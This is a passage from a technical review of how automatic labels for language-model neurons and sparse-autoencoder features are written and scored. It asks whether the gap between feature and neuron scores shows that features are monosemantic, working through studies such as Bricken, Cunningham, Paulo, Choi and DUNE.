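Revision raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Some of the gain may come from selection, as with PRISM. Five rounds of eight candidates give up to 40 chances to score well, and if the final score uses the same text as the selection, it will be somewhat too high.

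*NeuronScope* presents these results as an improvement on single-pass methods, which don't revise their labels. However, the baseline is *NeuronScope* without the revision step, so both versions have the same number of labels. The experiment shows that revising labels helps, but it doesn't show that several labels predict a neuron better than one. The comparison with an earlier single-label method consists of labels for five neurons printed side by side, without scores.

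In one of these cases, *NeuronScope* seems to have split a single concept. The earlier method described neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B as firing on the names of certain American cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. *NeuronScope* produced three labels: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and the names of populated places worldwide. Each label covers all or nearly all of what the one before it covers. They look like narrow, medium and broad guesses about the same trigger, but the method would count them as three concepts.

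Triggers can also disappear between the first explanations and the final labels. For neuron 8893 in the same layer, one of the first explanations was about calculation, with words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". The others were about comments and faulty code. All six final labels are about code, and none mentions calculation. PRISM would be less likely to lose a trigger that had its own group of excerpts, because PRISM labels every group.

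*NeuronScope* scores each label separately. It defines the task as pairing each label with the neuron's excerpts that belong to that concept, but its scoring formula uses held-out text in general. For the invented neuron that fires on Korean text and HTTP requests, this choice changes the correlation for "Korean" from 0.70 over all 1,000 excerpts to 1.00 without the HTTP requests. Testing on all excerpts also means that a label scores higher if GPT-4o widens it to cover the other triggers, which would undo the split. *NeuronScope* gives no rule for combining label scores into one score per neuron, so the figures in the table could be averages over labels or something else.

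### A weighted sum of concepts

A set of labels can also make a single prediction together. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) did this for image models in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, before PRISM and *NeuronScope*. They wanted labels to cover weak activations too, because they had found that the strongest ones account for little of a neuron's effect. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero and measured the change in the model's accuracy and loss on each image. The 0.2% of images with the highest activation accounted for only 1.5% of a neuron's total effect, and the top 10% for 31%.

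Their label is a list of concepts with weights, and the predicted activation on an image x is

s(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ P(cⱼ | x)

where P(cⱼ | x) is the probability that the image shows concept cⱼ. This probability can come from human annotations or from SigLIP, a model that judges how well a text matches an image. To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng minimise the squared difference between the predictions and the real activations on 70% of the images, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. They then build the final list one concept at a time. At each step they try the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and add the one that improves the prediction most. The list ends when it has ten concepts or when another would help too little, so its length can vary from neuron to neuron.

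They report ablation scores more than three times as high as those of earlier methods for image models. The comparison counts the whole list as one prediction, so a longer list doesn't score higher just because it has more chances to be right.

Weights also prevent an incomplete label from scoring higher than a complete one when the triggers differ in strength. If a neuron's activation is 10 on Korean text and 2 on HTTP requests, the label "10 × Korean + 2 × HTTP requests" would have a correlation of 1.00. A wrong item should get a weight near zero, and the search would normally leave it out.

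However, the method can only use concepts from a prepared list, so it would have to approximate any other trigger. A sum also poorly describes conditions that depend on each other. EleutherAI's feature for "stop" after "don't" would need its own entry, because adding a weight for "stop" to a weight for "don't" predicts some activation whenever either word appears alone. Having several large weights also doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because the concepts may be related, as in Oikarinen and Weng's own example of a neuron described by "dog" and "pet".

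### Labels with a grammar

Huang and colleagues suggested writing labels in something closer to a programming language. Boggust, Ren and colleagues designed such a language in *Semantic Regexes* (2025), after looking through thousands of units on Neuronpedia. The language has three basic elements. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches all forms of a word, and a *field* matches anything in a category, so the field "color" matches "red" and "blue". A label can put elements in sequence, make one optional, restrict a match to a context such as politics, or join alternatives with a vertical bar.

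The bar makes disjunctive labels explicit. Boggust and colleagues give the example `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]` for a simple polysemantic feature. As with the component format from Ma and colleagues, an evaluator can test each part separately. But a label can have more alternatives than concepts, because the language doesn't specify whether a symbol matches both upper and lower case, and the explainer sometimes writes "fruit" and "Fruit" as two alternatives.

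Boggust and colleagues tested the format on 100 dictionary features per layer from three dictionaries, with GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer. They compared it with ordinary labels written using two prompts, one based on Bills and colleagues' and the other on Paulo and colleagues'. Detection is balanced accuracy, as before. Clarity resembles PRISM's AUC, but guessing scores 0 instead of 0.5. Each cell gives the range across the three dictionaries.

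| Format | Excerpts shown to the explainer | Detection | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label, prompt based on Bills and colleagues | 5 | 0.77 to 0.79 | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Ordinary label, prompt based on Paulo and colleagues | 20 | 0.85 to 0.86 | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| Semantic regex | 10 | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.47 to 0.68 |

Boggust and colleagues describe semantic regexes as on par with ordinary labels. That is fair for clarity, but on detection the regexes score five to seven points lower than labels from the better of the two prompts. The scorer may account for part of the gap, because it was given a brief description of the regex language and sometimes misinterpreted it. The number of excerpts also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format.

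The clearer gains are in length and consistency. The median semantic regex is 41 characters long, compared with 139 for labels from the higher-scoring prompt. When the explainer received different excerpts for the same feature, it produced the same semantic regex 34% of the time, while the higher-scoring prompt never produced the same label twice.

Boggust and colleagues ran a user study in which 24 AI experts from their own organisation read labels for 12 features. For each label, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. Their score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. On average, participants did as well or better with the semantic regex for 9 of the 12 features.

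Extra words in the ordinary labels seem to have misled people. One feature fires on "expected to", and its ordinary label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. A participant therefore offered, as a near miss, a sentence that merely mentioned the phrase, but it activated the feature strongly. For a feature that fires on days of the week in full sentences, it was instead the bare label that led people astray. They wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only weakly.

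Boggust and colleagues chose the 12 features because both kinds of label described them accurately, so the study doesn't show how people cope with units that are hard to label. They write that semantic regexes "are not a solution to polysemanticity". For one badly entangled feature, the explainer joined "by", an opening parenthesis, "last", "then" and many other symbols with vertical bars. A grammar makes such a list easier to parse but doesn't help the explainer find which items belong on it.

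### One good label and four poor ones

The usual PRISM result for GPT-2 XL is one fairly good label and four weak ones. If the best label averages 0.85 and all five average 0.65, the other four must average

(5 × 0.65 − 0.85) / 4 = 0.60

The same calculation gives 0.49 for labels taken from other neurons. The weak labels are therefore only slightly better than labels from other neurons, and the score of the set depends mainly on how the evaluator treats the weak labels.

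Three obvious rules for scoring a set of labels are to take the best label's score, take the mean score, or treat the whole set as one label that covers an excerpt if any of its labels does. The table compares the F1 scores these rules give over 1,000 excerpts for the invented neuron, which fires on 10 Korean excerpts and 10 HTTP requests. Suppose each wrong label covers 25 excerpts on which the neuron does not fire, and no two labels overlap.

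| Set of labels | Best label | Mean | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Korean" and four wrong labels | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| "Korean", "HTTP requests" and three wrong labels | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| "Korean" alone | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "Korean" and "HTTP requests" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The best-label rule gives all four sets the same score because it doesn't penalize wrong labels or reward a second correct one. With real test data, it favours methods that write more labels, since every additional label is another chance of a high score. A researcher who uses this rule needs a control with the same number of random labels. Using the rule also means assuming that the reader of the set will know which label is the good one.

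The mean penalises the wrong labels heavily, but it can't distinguish "Korean" alone from the complete pair. It also penalises splitting. "Korean or HTTP requests" has an F1 of 1.00 as one label but averages 0.67 as two, because each misses half of the neuron's firings. PRISM's AUC avoids this because it doesn't penalise omissions, so both labels would score close to 1, but so would "Korean" alone. Under the mean, a method can raise its score by keeping only its safest label, even if the others describe real triggers.

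Only the whole-list rule both ranks the complete pair above "Korean" alone and penalises the wrong labels. The penalty depends on how common the wrong labels' subjects are. If each of the four wrong labels covered one excerpt instead of 25, the first set would get 0.59 instead of 0.15. The penalty would also be small under balanced accuracy, which gives the first set 0.70 and "Korean" alone 0.75. Scorers' mistakes on long lists would lower the scores of correct lists too.

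Fitting weights, as Oikarinen and Weng do, reduces the penalty for wrong labels under the whole-list rule. The four wrong labels would get weights near zero, so the first set would score about as well as "Korean" alone, but anyone reading the weights could see which labels to delete.

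## Comparing the scores of neurons and dictionary features

Researchers also use label scores to compare neurons with dictionary features. They label and score a sample of each, and the difference between the two average scores is the *score gap*. In the studies below that compare the two directly, dictionary features score higher. Researchers usually interpret this to mean that dictionary features mix fewer concepts than neurons do.

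The reasoning is that a short label can describe a unit with one trigger, but not a unit with several unrelated ones. Suppose a unit has k equally common triggers, the explainer names only one, and the scorer makes no mistakes. The label then covers a share 1/k of the positives and none of the negatives, so

balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + 1/k)

The score is 100% for a unit with one trigger, 75% for two, 63% for four and 56% for eight. If every label were like this, we could work out from a unit's score how many triggers it has.

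This link does not hold for other kinds of label. A correct list of triggers scores 100% no matter how long it is, and the broad label in the worked example scored 91%. A gap between neuron and feature scores is therefore most informative about mixing when the explainer writes single-concept labels for both.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) rely on this reasoning in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They ask whether their features are less polysemantic "and are therefore more interpretable", and measure interpretability with label scores. But even if less mixing always raises scores, a higher score is evidence of less mixing only when no other difference between the units explains it.

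### Hand ratings in a one-layer model

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared the 512 neurons of their one-layer model with the 4,096 features in their dictionary. They left out 168 features that were never active in 100 million examples and 292 that were active in fewer than one in a million, so their results apply to the other 89% of the dictionary. In their experience, almost none of these very rare features are interpretable.

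"Towards Monosemanticity" gives more weight to human judgement than to any automatic measure. One author rated neurons and features without knowing which were which. For each unit, he looked at excerpts from the whole activation range and at the tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next, then formed an interpretation. He scored the interpretation out of 14, with up to 3 points for his confidence in it, 5 for how well the excerpts fitted it, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was.

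The rater scored different activation levels separately. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and each unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals, and he rated 412 intervals from 162 units, or about two and a half per unit. The median neuron scored 0, which meant he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 "quite interpretable".

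The rating measures whether a single interpretation fits, so people might still be able to describe a neuron rated 0 with a list. The same team described one of their neurons with a list of four triggers. Because it looks for a single interpretation, the rating is better evidence of whether a neuron mixes unrelated triggers than a score that gives full marks to a correct list. It is less good at detecting broad interpretations, because one that fitted everything could get 11 points with none for specificity. The ratings also come from one person, who had an interest in the method's success. He may sometimes have guessed which units were neurons, since a set of unrelated excerpts would be a strong clue.

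Bricken and colleagues sampled excerpts from the whole range of activations because polysemantic neurons often look monosemantic in the excerpts that activate them most strongly. If only those excerpts were scored, a neuron that fires strongly on Korean text and weakly on HTTP requests could score as well as a dictionary feature that fires only on Korean text.

Sampling equally from equal-width intervals still gives strong activations more weight than they would have if excerpts were sampled by frequency. If 90% of a unit's firings fell in the weakest of the 11 intervals, that interval would supply only about 9% of the excerpts.

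### Claude's predictions for the same units

To compare more units, Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 2 write labels and predict activations from them. For each unit, Claude 2 made 540 predictions, one for each token in 60 nine-token excerpts. Six excerpts came from the top of the unit's activation range, 24 came from the rest of the range, and ten were random. The other 20 contained the tokens on which the unit fires most strongly, but in different contexts.

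These 20 excerpts are near-miss negatives if the unit depends on context. For a feature that fires on "the" in text about machine learning, they would contain "the" in text about other subjects, and the label "the word 'the'" would score poorly on them. This makes the test harder than the one Bills and colleagues used in the same year, which mixed the most strongly activating excerpts with random ones.

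The score is a rank correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the real activations. A unit scored zero if Claude predicted the same value for every token. Features scored significantly higher than neurons, and ordinary correlation gave almost the same result.

Two details of the prompt may have widened the gap. Claude received eight worked examples written by people, apparently all about dictionary features, so it had no example of how to describe a neuron. The prompt also asked for a succinct label without specific examples of activating tokens, which discourages the kind of list that a neuron with four triggers needs. This instruction makes the score more sensitive to mixing, but some neurons may have scored badly because Claude couldn't list their triggers.

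A fault in the labels probably didn't cause the gap. Claude sometimes failed to mark where its label began, so the scorer received all of its reasoning, which could include words on which the unit fires. This happened for 19% of neurons and 13% of features, so if it raised scores at all, it did so more often for neurons. Scores for these long explanations did not differ significantly from the rest.

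The choice of excerpts mattered much more. In ordinary text, most dictionary features in this model fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, but half of the test excerpts came from their recorded firings. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving each token from a random excerpt a weight of 1, and each token from an activation interval a weight of

share of tokens on which the unit fires × share of those firings in the interval

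For a feature that fires on one token in 10,000, an interval containing a tenth of its firings gets a weight of 0.00001. Almost all the weight therefore falls on the random excerpts, where the feature almost never fires. With these weights, many features scored close to zero, while neurons were less affected.

Bricken and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the weighting, which favours labels that describe when a feature is inactive and heavily penalises even a few false alarms. They suggest that neurons did better because they fired more often in the random excerpts. On average, 54% of a neuron's activations in those excerpts were zero, compared with 88% of a feature's. The 88% is surprisingly low, since a feature that fires on at most one token in a thousand should be inactive on at least 99.9% of random tokens.

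Still, the heavy penalty is partly justified, because a label that covers slightly too much text can have very low precision if the feature is rare, as the Socrates example showed. But the random excerpts contained only 90 tokens per unit, far too few to estimate precision for such features. The unweighted scores show that Claude can recognise a feature's firings in a sample where they are common, which is easier than finding them in ordinary text.

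### Predicting the next token

Bricken and colleagues also tested whether a label predicts a unit's effect on the model's output. They gave Claude the label it had written earlier and 100 tokens, 50 that the unit makes more likely to come next and 50 chosen at random. Claude had to say whether each token could plausibly follow when the unit fires.

On average, Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%. The medians were 74% and 53%, so for half of the neurons the labels helped little or not at all. The test left out the most strongly promoted tokens, which Claude had seen when it wrote the labels.

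This result supports the activation scores because the autoencoder trains only on activations, not on the model's output. If its features were just convenient ways to divide up the activations, their labels would have no obvious reason to predict which tokens the features promote. The test also doesn't depend on how often a unit fires, so features can't do well just because they rarely fire. A neuron with several triggers might promote several unrelated groups of tokens, and a label that named one trigger would miss most of them.

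### Directions in the residual stream

Cunningham and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023 with Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers. They mostly studied its residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. The entries of this vector are not neurons as the first section defines them, because the model doesn't apply a function like ReLU to each one. There is therefore little reason to expect single entries to correspond to concepts, and the entries were no more interpretable than random directions.

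The comparison included two older methods for finding directions as stronger baselines. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions along which the distribution of activations looks least like a bell curve. The comparison used scores for 150 units of each type in each layer.

The scoring followed the method of Bills and colleagues, but with GPT-3.5 as the simulator. GPT-4 wrote each label from five of the 20 strongest excerpts. The test used five other strong excerpts and five random ones, each with 64 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues required the random excerpts to have some variation in activation, so the test had no excerpts in which the neuron or feature never fired. Such excerpts best expose a broad label.

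Dictionary features scored far higher than every baseline in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4, features were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the baselines. This may be because the autoencoders work less well in later layers, or because the features there are harder to label from excerpts. Those features may be more complex, or may be best explained by the tokens they promote, which GPT-4 couldn't see.

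The scores varied widely within a single layer. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The label with the highest score was disjunctive. It described strong activation on "the number '5'" and weaker activation on personal names and some nouns. The weaker activations may be noise, or the feature may be polysemantic. In either case, its score raised the average for dictionary features, and the paper uses that average as evidence that the features are less polysemantic.

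Cunningham and colleagues also scored labels on random excerpts alone, in case the strongest excerpts made the task too easy. Scores were much lower, but features still did better than the baselines, especially in the early layers. The researchers think this test underestimates the advantage of features, which fire on fewer tokens in a random excerpt.

Two individual units show what the average scores may reflect. One dictionary feature fires mostly on apostrophes, and its weaker firings are often on other punctuation marks. Apostrophes are also common among the strongest activations of the residual stream entry that best represents them, but they account for very few of its middle and weak activations. A test on only the strongest excerpts would make the two units look much more alike.

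Many dictionary features scored higher than the actual neurons in the same layer, but many others never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the features were active enough to label. Features that rarely or never fire have no scores, so they can't lower the dictionary's average.

### Making the units equally sparse

Dictionary features fire rarely by design, while many neurons are active on a large share of tokens. This difference could create a gap in scores even if both kinds of unit mixed the same number of concepts. A unit that is active on almost every token has many weak activations with no clear pattern, and any test that includes them will lower its score.

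Researchers have tried to remove this difference. A 2023 forum post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, removed the constant that keeps a feature silent until its direction is strongly present. The learned directions still scored higher than every baseline in the two parts of Pythia-70M that it tested. Cunningham and colleagues instead made the baselines sparser. At each token, they kept only as many of the strongest PCA or ICA directions as a typical dictionary has active features. This explained only a small part of the gap in scores.

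Paulo and colleagues applied the same control to neurons. Neurons in the models they studied, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, use smooth activation functions and are rarely exactly zero, so almost every excerpt would count as a positive. To avoid this, they kept only the 32 or 256 most active neurons at each token and treated the rest as inactive. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and scored the labels, using 100 excerpts from the whole activation range and 100 random negatives.

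The table gives the median scores. Randomly assigned labels get 0.51 on both tests.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features, residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features, neuron layers | 0.79 | 0.79 |
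| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The control removes most of the difference in how many units are active at once, since fewer than 60 features are active on a typical token. It also removes a neuron's weak activations, which often include its minor triggers. The control should therefore favour neurons, but features still score much higher.

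Keeping only the top 32 neurons doesn't make each neuron fire as rarely as a dictionary feature. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so when 32 are active, each fires on 0.22% of tokens on average. In the larger Gemma dictionary, with 60 of 262,000 features active, the average is about 0.02%, or a tenth as often. The smaller Gemma dictionary is a closer match. About 30 to 70 of its 16,000 features are active at once, depending on the layer, so each fires on 0.2% to 0.4% of tokens on average. This is similar to the rate for the top 32 neurons if Gemma's layers have about as many neurons as Llama's. The detection gap is 0.11 for the smaller dictionary and 0.15 for the larger one.

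Further sparsity would probably not close the gaps in Llama, which are between 0.24 and 0.30. Going from 256 neurons to 32 makes each neuron fire an eighth as often, but it raised the median scores by at most 0.01 in Llama and by 0.02 or 0.03 in Gemma. Cunningham and colleagues also found only a weak correlation, reported as 0.24 in one place and 0.15 in another, between a unit's score and how far its activations are concentrated in a few extreme values.

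Part of the gap in the Llama and Gemma results could come from comparing units at different points in the network. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the neurons' own activations, while Paulo and colleagues' dictionaries decompose the residual stream or the output of a layer of neurons. The difference in location probably explains only a small part of the gap, since the two Llama dictionaries come from different places and their median scores differ by only 0.02 to 0.04.

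The neuron and feature scores also overlap somewhat, which the medians don't show. In Gemma, a quarter of the top 32 neurons score above 0.70 on fuzzing, and a quarter of the features in the larger dictionary score below 0.67, so some neurons are easier to label than many features. The overlap is much smaller in Llama, where a quarter of the top 32 neurons score above 0.59 on detection and only a quarter of the residual-stream features score below 0.68.

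If mixing were the only thing lowering these scores, then by the formula at the start of this section, a detection score of 0.59 would correspond to between five and six equally common triggers, and a score of 0.74 to about two. The score for Llama's neurons, 0.53, would correspond to about 17, but their labels are more likely just bad, because 0.53 is only two points above the score for labels assigned at random. The formula also gives about two triggers for the typical Gemma feature, so even taken at face value, the scores wouldn't show that most features are monosemantic.

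### Better labels for neurons

Neurons might also score badly because explainers are bad at describing them. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce put considerable effort into improving neuron labels. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), they labelled all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for about $0.046 each.

Choi and colleagues chose neurons over dictionary features because good neuron labels had proved useful for understanding the model, and because using neurons avoids the computation needed to train autoencoders. They also argue that neurons are worth watching because they mix concepts. Using their labels, they identified "bible" neurons that fire on text unrelated to the Bible. If superposition causes such firings, they could help to explain the model's errors. This is a reason to study polysemantic neurons, but it doesn't suggest that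 neurons are less mixed than features. Choi and colleagues say their method would also work for dictionary features.

Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, so Choi and colleagues wrote a separate label for each sign. One neuron has its highest activations on phrases such as "east coast", and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound. A single label would have to cover both groups. Labeling each sign separately is a simple way to split a neuron into two units, although each unit may still be polysemantic.

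The explainer generated 25 candidate labels for each of the two from 10 to 20 of the strongest excerpts. A simulator then scored the candidates, and Choi and colleagues kept the best. They had trained the explainer on earlier winning labels so that it needed fewer attempts to produce a good one. They also trained the simulator on real activations paired with labels.

Writing several candidate labels can greatly raise a neuron's best score. For one neuron, five candidates from an untrained explainer scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The best one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while another described mentions of stability and reliability. The neuron seems to respond to a spelling pattern, which only one candidate described well. If the explainer had written only one label, the neuron could easily have looked impossible to label.

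On 100 random neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's labels scored 0.55. The expert wrote about three labels per neuron and could use the simulator to improve them. Choi and colleagues chose the best automatic label and the best human label for each neuron on one set of excerpts and scored them on another, so selection didn't inflate these scores as it did PRISM's best-of-five results.

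But the simulator had been trained on labels much like the ones it was scoring. When Choi and colleagues replaced it with an untrained Llama 3.1 70B, the automatic labels scored 0.38 and the expert's labels scored 0.34. Changing the simulator therefore changed the automatic labels' score by 0.23, about as much as the smallest gap between features and neurons in Llama. They warn that a trained simulator may learn patterns that no human reader would find in the label.

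The test excerpts also favoured high scores. Each test used 20 of the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones, so four fifths came from the part of the range where polysemantic neurons look simplest. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't represent the neurons' full behaviour, and that a neuron can affect the model's output at activations the labels don't cover. Their results show that explainers can describe a neuron's strongest firings much better than the early scores suggested, but not whether the neuron has other triggers.

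### Sparse circuits made of neurons

More recent work has questioned whether neurons are as poor a unit as their low label scores suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues report that neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs". They use neurons for circuit tracing, which identifies the units inside a model that produce a particular behaviour.

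This result is compatible with a large score gap. A circuit is sparse if a few units account for the model's behaviour on some set of inputs. If the inputs are all sentences about state capitals, a neuron that fires on both capitals and HTTP requests could be one of those units, and its response to HTTP requests would not matter. A researcher could correctly label the neuron's role in that circuit without having a good label for everything it fires on.

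### Which gaps are comparable

The table summarises the comparisons. "Whole range" means that the researchers took excerpts from all activation levels.

| Study | Units compared | Scorer and measure | Test material | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Features and neurons, one-layer model | Human rating, 0 to 14 | Whole range | 12 points (medians) |
| Bricken and colleagues | Same model and dictionary | Claude 2, rank correlation | Whole range, random excerpts and near misses | Features higher |
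| Bricken and colleagues | Same model and dictionary | Claude 2, next-token accuracy | 50 promoted and 50 random tokens | 16 percentage points (means) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Features and other directions, Pythia-70M | GPT-3.5, correlation | Strongest and random excerpts, all with some activation | Large in early layers, minimal in the last |
| Paulo and colleagues | Features and top 32 neurons, Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B, detection and fuzzing | Whole range and random negatives | 0.11 to 0.15 (medians) |
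| Paulo and colleagues | Features and top 32 neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B, detection and fuzzing | Whole range and random negatives | 0.24 to 0.30 (medians) |
| Choi and colleagues | Neurons only, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Trained or untrained simulator, correlation | 20 strongest and 5 random excerpts | None measured |

Only the two gaps from Paulo and colleagues in the table can be compared directly, because that study used the same scorer, measures and sampling for both models. But the dictionaries differ in size and training, so the larger gap in Llama doesn't show that its neurons are more mixed than Gemma's. In all three results from Bricken and colleagues, features score better than neurons. These results describe the same model and dictionary on different scales, so they can't be averaged or ranked by size.

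Comparing scores across studies can even reverse the usual gap and put neurons ahead of dictionary features. With an untrained Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, Choi and colleagues' neuron labels averaged 0.38. Paulo and colleagues used the same model to simulate dictionary features of Gemma 2 9B, and the median was 0.29. This comparison favors the neurons because each neuron label was the best of 25, and most of its test excerpts were among those that activated the neuron most strongly. Paulo and colleagues sampled the whole activation range, where both kinds of unit are harder to predict.

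## Checking whether a score gap shows monosemanticity

Inferring monosemanticity from a score gap requires assuming that short labels work well for monosemantic units and badly for polysemantic ones. The table gives examples of units that do and don't fit this assumption.

| | Easy to describe briefly | Hard to describe briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic | Fires on the word "blue" | Fires on a single pattern that people have no word for |
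| Polysemantic | Fires on Korean text and HTTP requests | Fires on thirty unrelated things |

A score measures how well a short text predicts a unit's activations. The unit that fires on Korean text and HTTP requests can therefore get a high score, while the unit with the nameless pattern will get a low one no matter how good the explainer is. A score gap can show that two units belong in different columns of the table, but whether a unit is monosemantic depends on its row.

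Suppose a share p of some group of units is monosemantic. A share u of the monosemantic units have a good short label, and so do a share v of the polysemantic ones. If the explainer always finds a good label where one exists, the share of units with high scores is

H = p·u + (1 − p)·v

If u and v are the same for neurons and features, and u is larger than v, then a gap in favour of features means that more of them are monosemantic. But u and v could differ between neurons and features. Suppose 30% of neurons and 30% of features are monosemantic, with u = 0.9 and v = 0.6 for features, and u = 0.5 and v = 0.2 for neurons. Then 69% of features and 29% of neurons get high scores, a gap of 40 points, although features are no more likely to be monosemantic. Only 39% of the high-scoring features are monosemantic.

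Such a difference is plausible because a feature with two triggers may fire on little else, while a neuron with one main trigger may also fire weakly on a lot of other text. The formula also implies that the gap becomes less informative about mixing as explainers get better at writing correct lists, because v rises towards u.

### Three mixed units with respectable scores

The three Gemma neurons in *DUNE* show how high a neuron with several triggers can score. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues give the following labels and excerpts for them.

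| Neuron | Label | Subjects of the printed excerpts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | "text describing software development and troubleshooting" | Web styling code, a challenge to a fight, small-town secrets | 0.64 |
| 331 | "text describing chemical processes and production" | Methanol vapours, ageing cells, database queries | 0.79 |
| 543 | "mathematical limits and infinity" | The limit of a logarithm, a chicken and waffle restaurant, a man on a no-fly list | 0.93 |

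None of the labels fits all three of its neuron's excerpts. The label for neuron 543 fits only one, yet it has the highest score. That score is well above the averages for neurons in this layer (0.62) and for features of the best dictionaries tested (0.81).

These scores appear to come from a very small test. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that in the benchmark software Bağcı and colleagues used, a score is the share of held-out passages that a judge model correctly classifies as activating the unit or not. The scores 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93 match 9, 11 and 13 correct answers out of 14. If there were 14 passages, adjacent scores differ by only two answers, which could easily be chance. The score is also plain accuracy, so if 10 of the 14 passages didn't activate the unit, a judge that always answered "no" would get 0.71, higher than the score of the label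 for neuron 139.

Three excerpts are also too few to show how often a neuron responds to each subject. If nearly all of neuron 543's strong firings are on mathematics, its label is better than the excerpts suggest. The example shows that a neuron can score high despite clear signs of mixing, but not how common such neurons are.

To separate the triggers, the DUNE method looks at what makes the neuron fire. The neurons in this experiment are entries in the vector that a layer writes to the residual stream, so each is a weighted sum of activations inside the layer:

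a = Σⱼ wⱼ qⱼ + b

Here qⱼ is the activation of an upstream unit j and wⱼ is its weight. For each of the 100,000 tokens with the highest activations, DUNE records all the terms wⱼqⱼ, and the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups tokens with similar patterns. Bağcı and colleagues assume that the model recognises different concepts through different upstream units. Each group becomes a subunit. If an upstream unit matters much more to some groups than to the others, the subunits for those groups divide its weight between them. Otherwise, all the subunits get equal parts. The subunits' activations therefore add up to the neuron's activation, so the split doesn't change the model's behaviour.

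DUNE splits neurons 139 and 543 into 24 subunits each and neuron 331 into 19. Bağcı and colleagues print labels for 18 of these 67 subunits but give no individual scores. The labels include font styles, the Middle East and dates in error logs for neuron 139; musicians and their albums for neuron 331; and sports statistics and copyright notices for neuron 543.

The number of subunits does not measure how many concepts a neuron has, because Bağcı and colleagues adjusted the clustering so that DUNE would produce about as many units as the dictionaries they compared it with. Subunits can also have negative activations, so one subunit may respond strongly to album reviews while others cancel it out and the neuron stays inactive.

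### Testing for a shared theme without a label

Bağcı and colleagues also used two tests that need no label. In one, a judge model is given four passages that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and must pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The other test measures how well a separate text encoder distinguishes activating passages from comparison passages. The table gives averages for the same layer of Gemma 3 270M. The last row covers ten dictionaries, three of which are transcoders, a variant that predicts a layer's output from its input.

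| Units | Label accuracy | Odd one out | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 62.1 | 20.3 | 66.9 |
| DUNE subunits | 75.9 | 20.8 | 69.5 |
| Dictionary features | 71.4 to 80.7 | 23.7 to 32.3 | 71.3 to 84.7 |

Splitting the neurons raised label accuracy by 14 points but barely changed how often the judge found the odd one out, which stayed close to chance. Two sets of units can therefore differ in label scores by as much as some published gaps, even when their activating passages look equally miscellaneous to a judge. Weak activations partly explain the judge's low success rate. When only passages above 75% of a subunit's highest activation counted as activating, the judge's success on DUNE subunits rose to 38.3%, compared with 42.6% for one of the dictionaries.

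Dictionary features did better than neurons on all three tests, which is independent but modest support for the usual reading of the score gap. If the judge recognises a share s of the odd passages and guesses the rest, its success rate is s + (1 − s)/5. The best result, 32.3%, corresponds to recognising only about 15% of the odd passages.

The tests disagreed in another model, Qwen3 0.6B. Features beat neurons by 5 to 14 points on label accuracy and by 3 to 4 points on finding the odd one out, but with the text encoder, neurons scored 69.8 and the features of all four dictionaries scored between 58 and 60. A researcher who used only the encoder would have concluded that the neurons were more coherent than the features.

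### Networks with random weights

If high scores depend on concepts a network has learned, dictionary features from a network with random weights should score badly. Bricken and colleagues tested this in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training an autoencoder on the result. They found mostly single-token features and features they couldn't interpret. Label scores clearly distinguished this model from the trained one, and the researchers concluded that training had created structure beyond what was already in the text.

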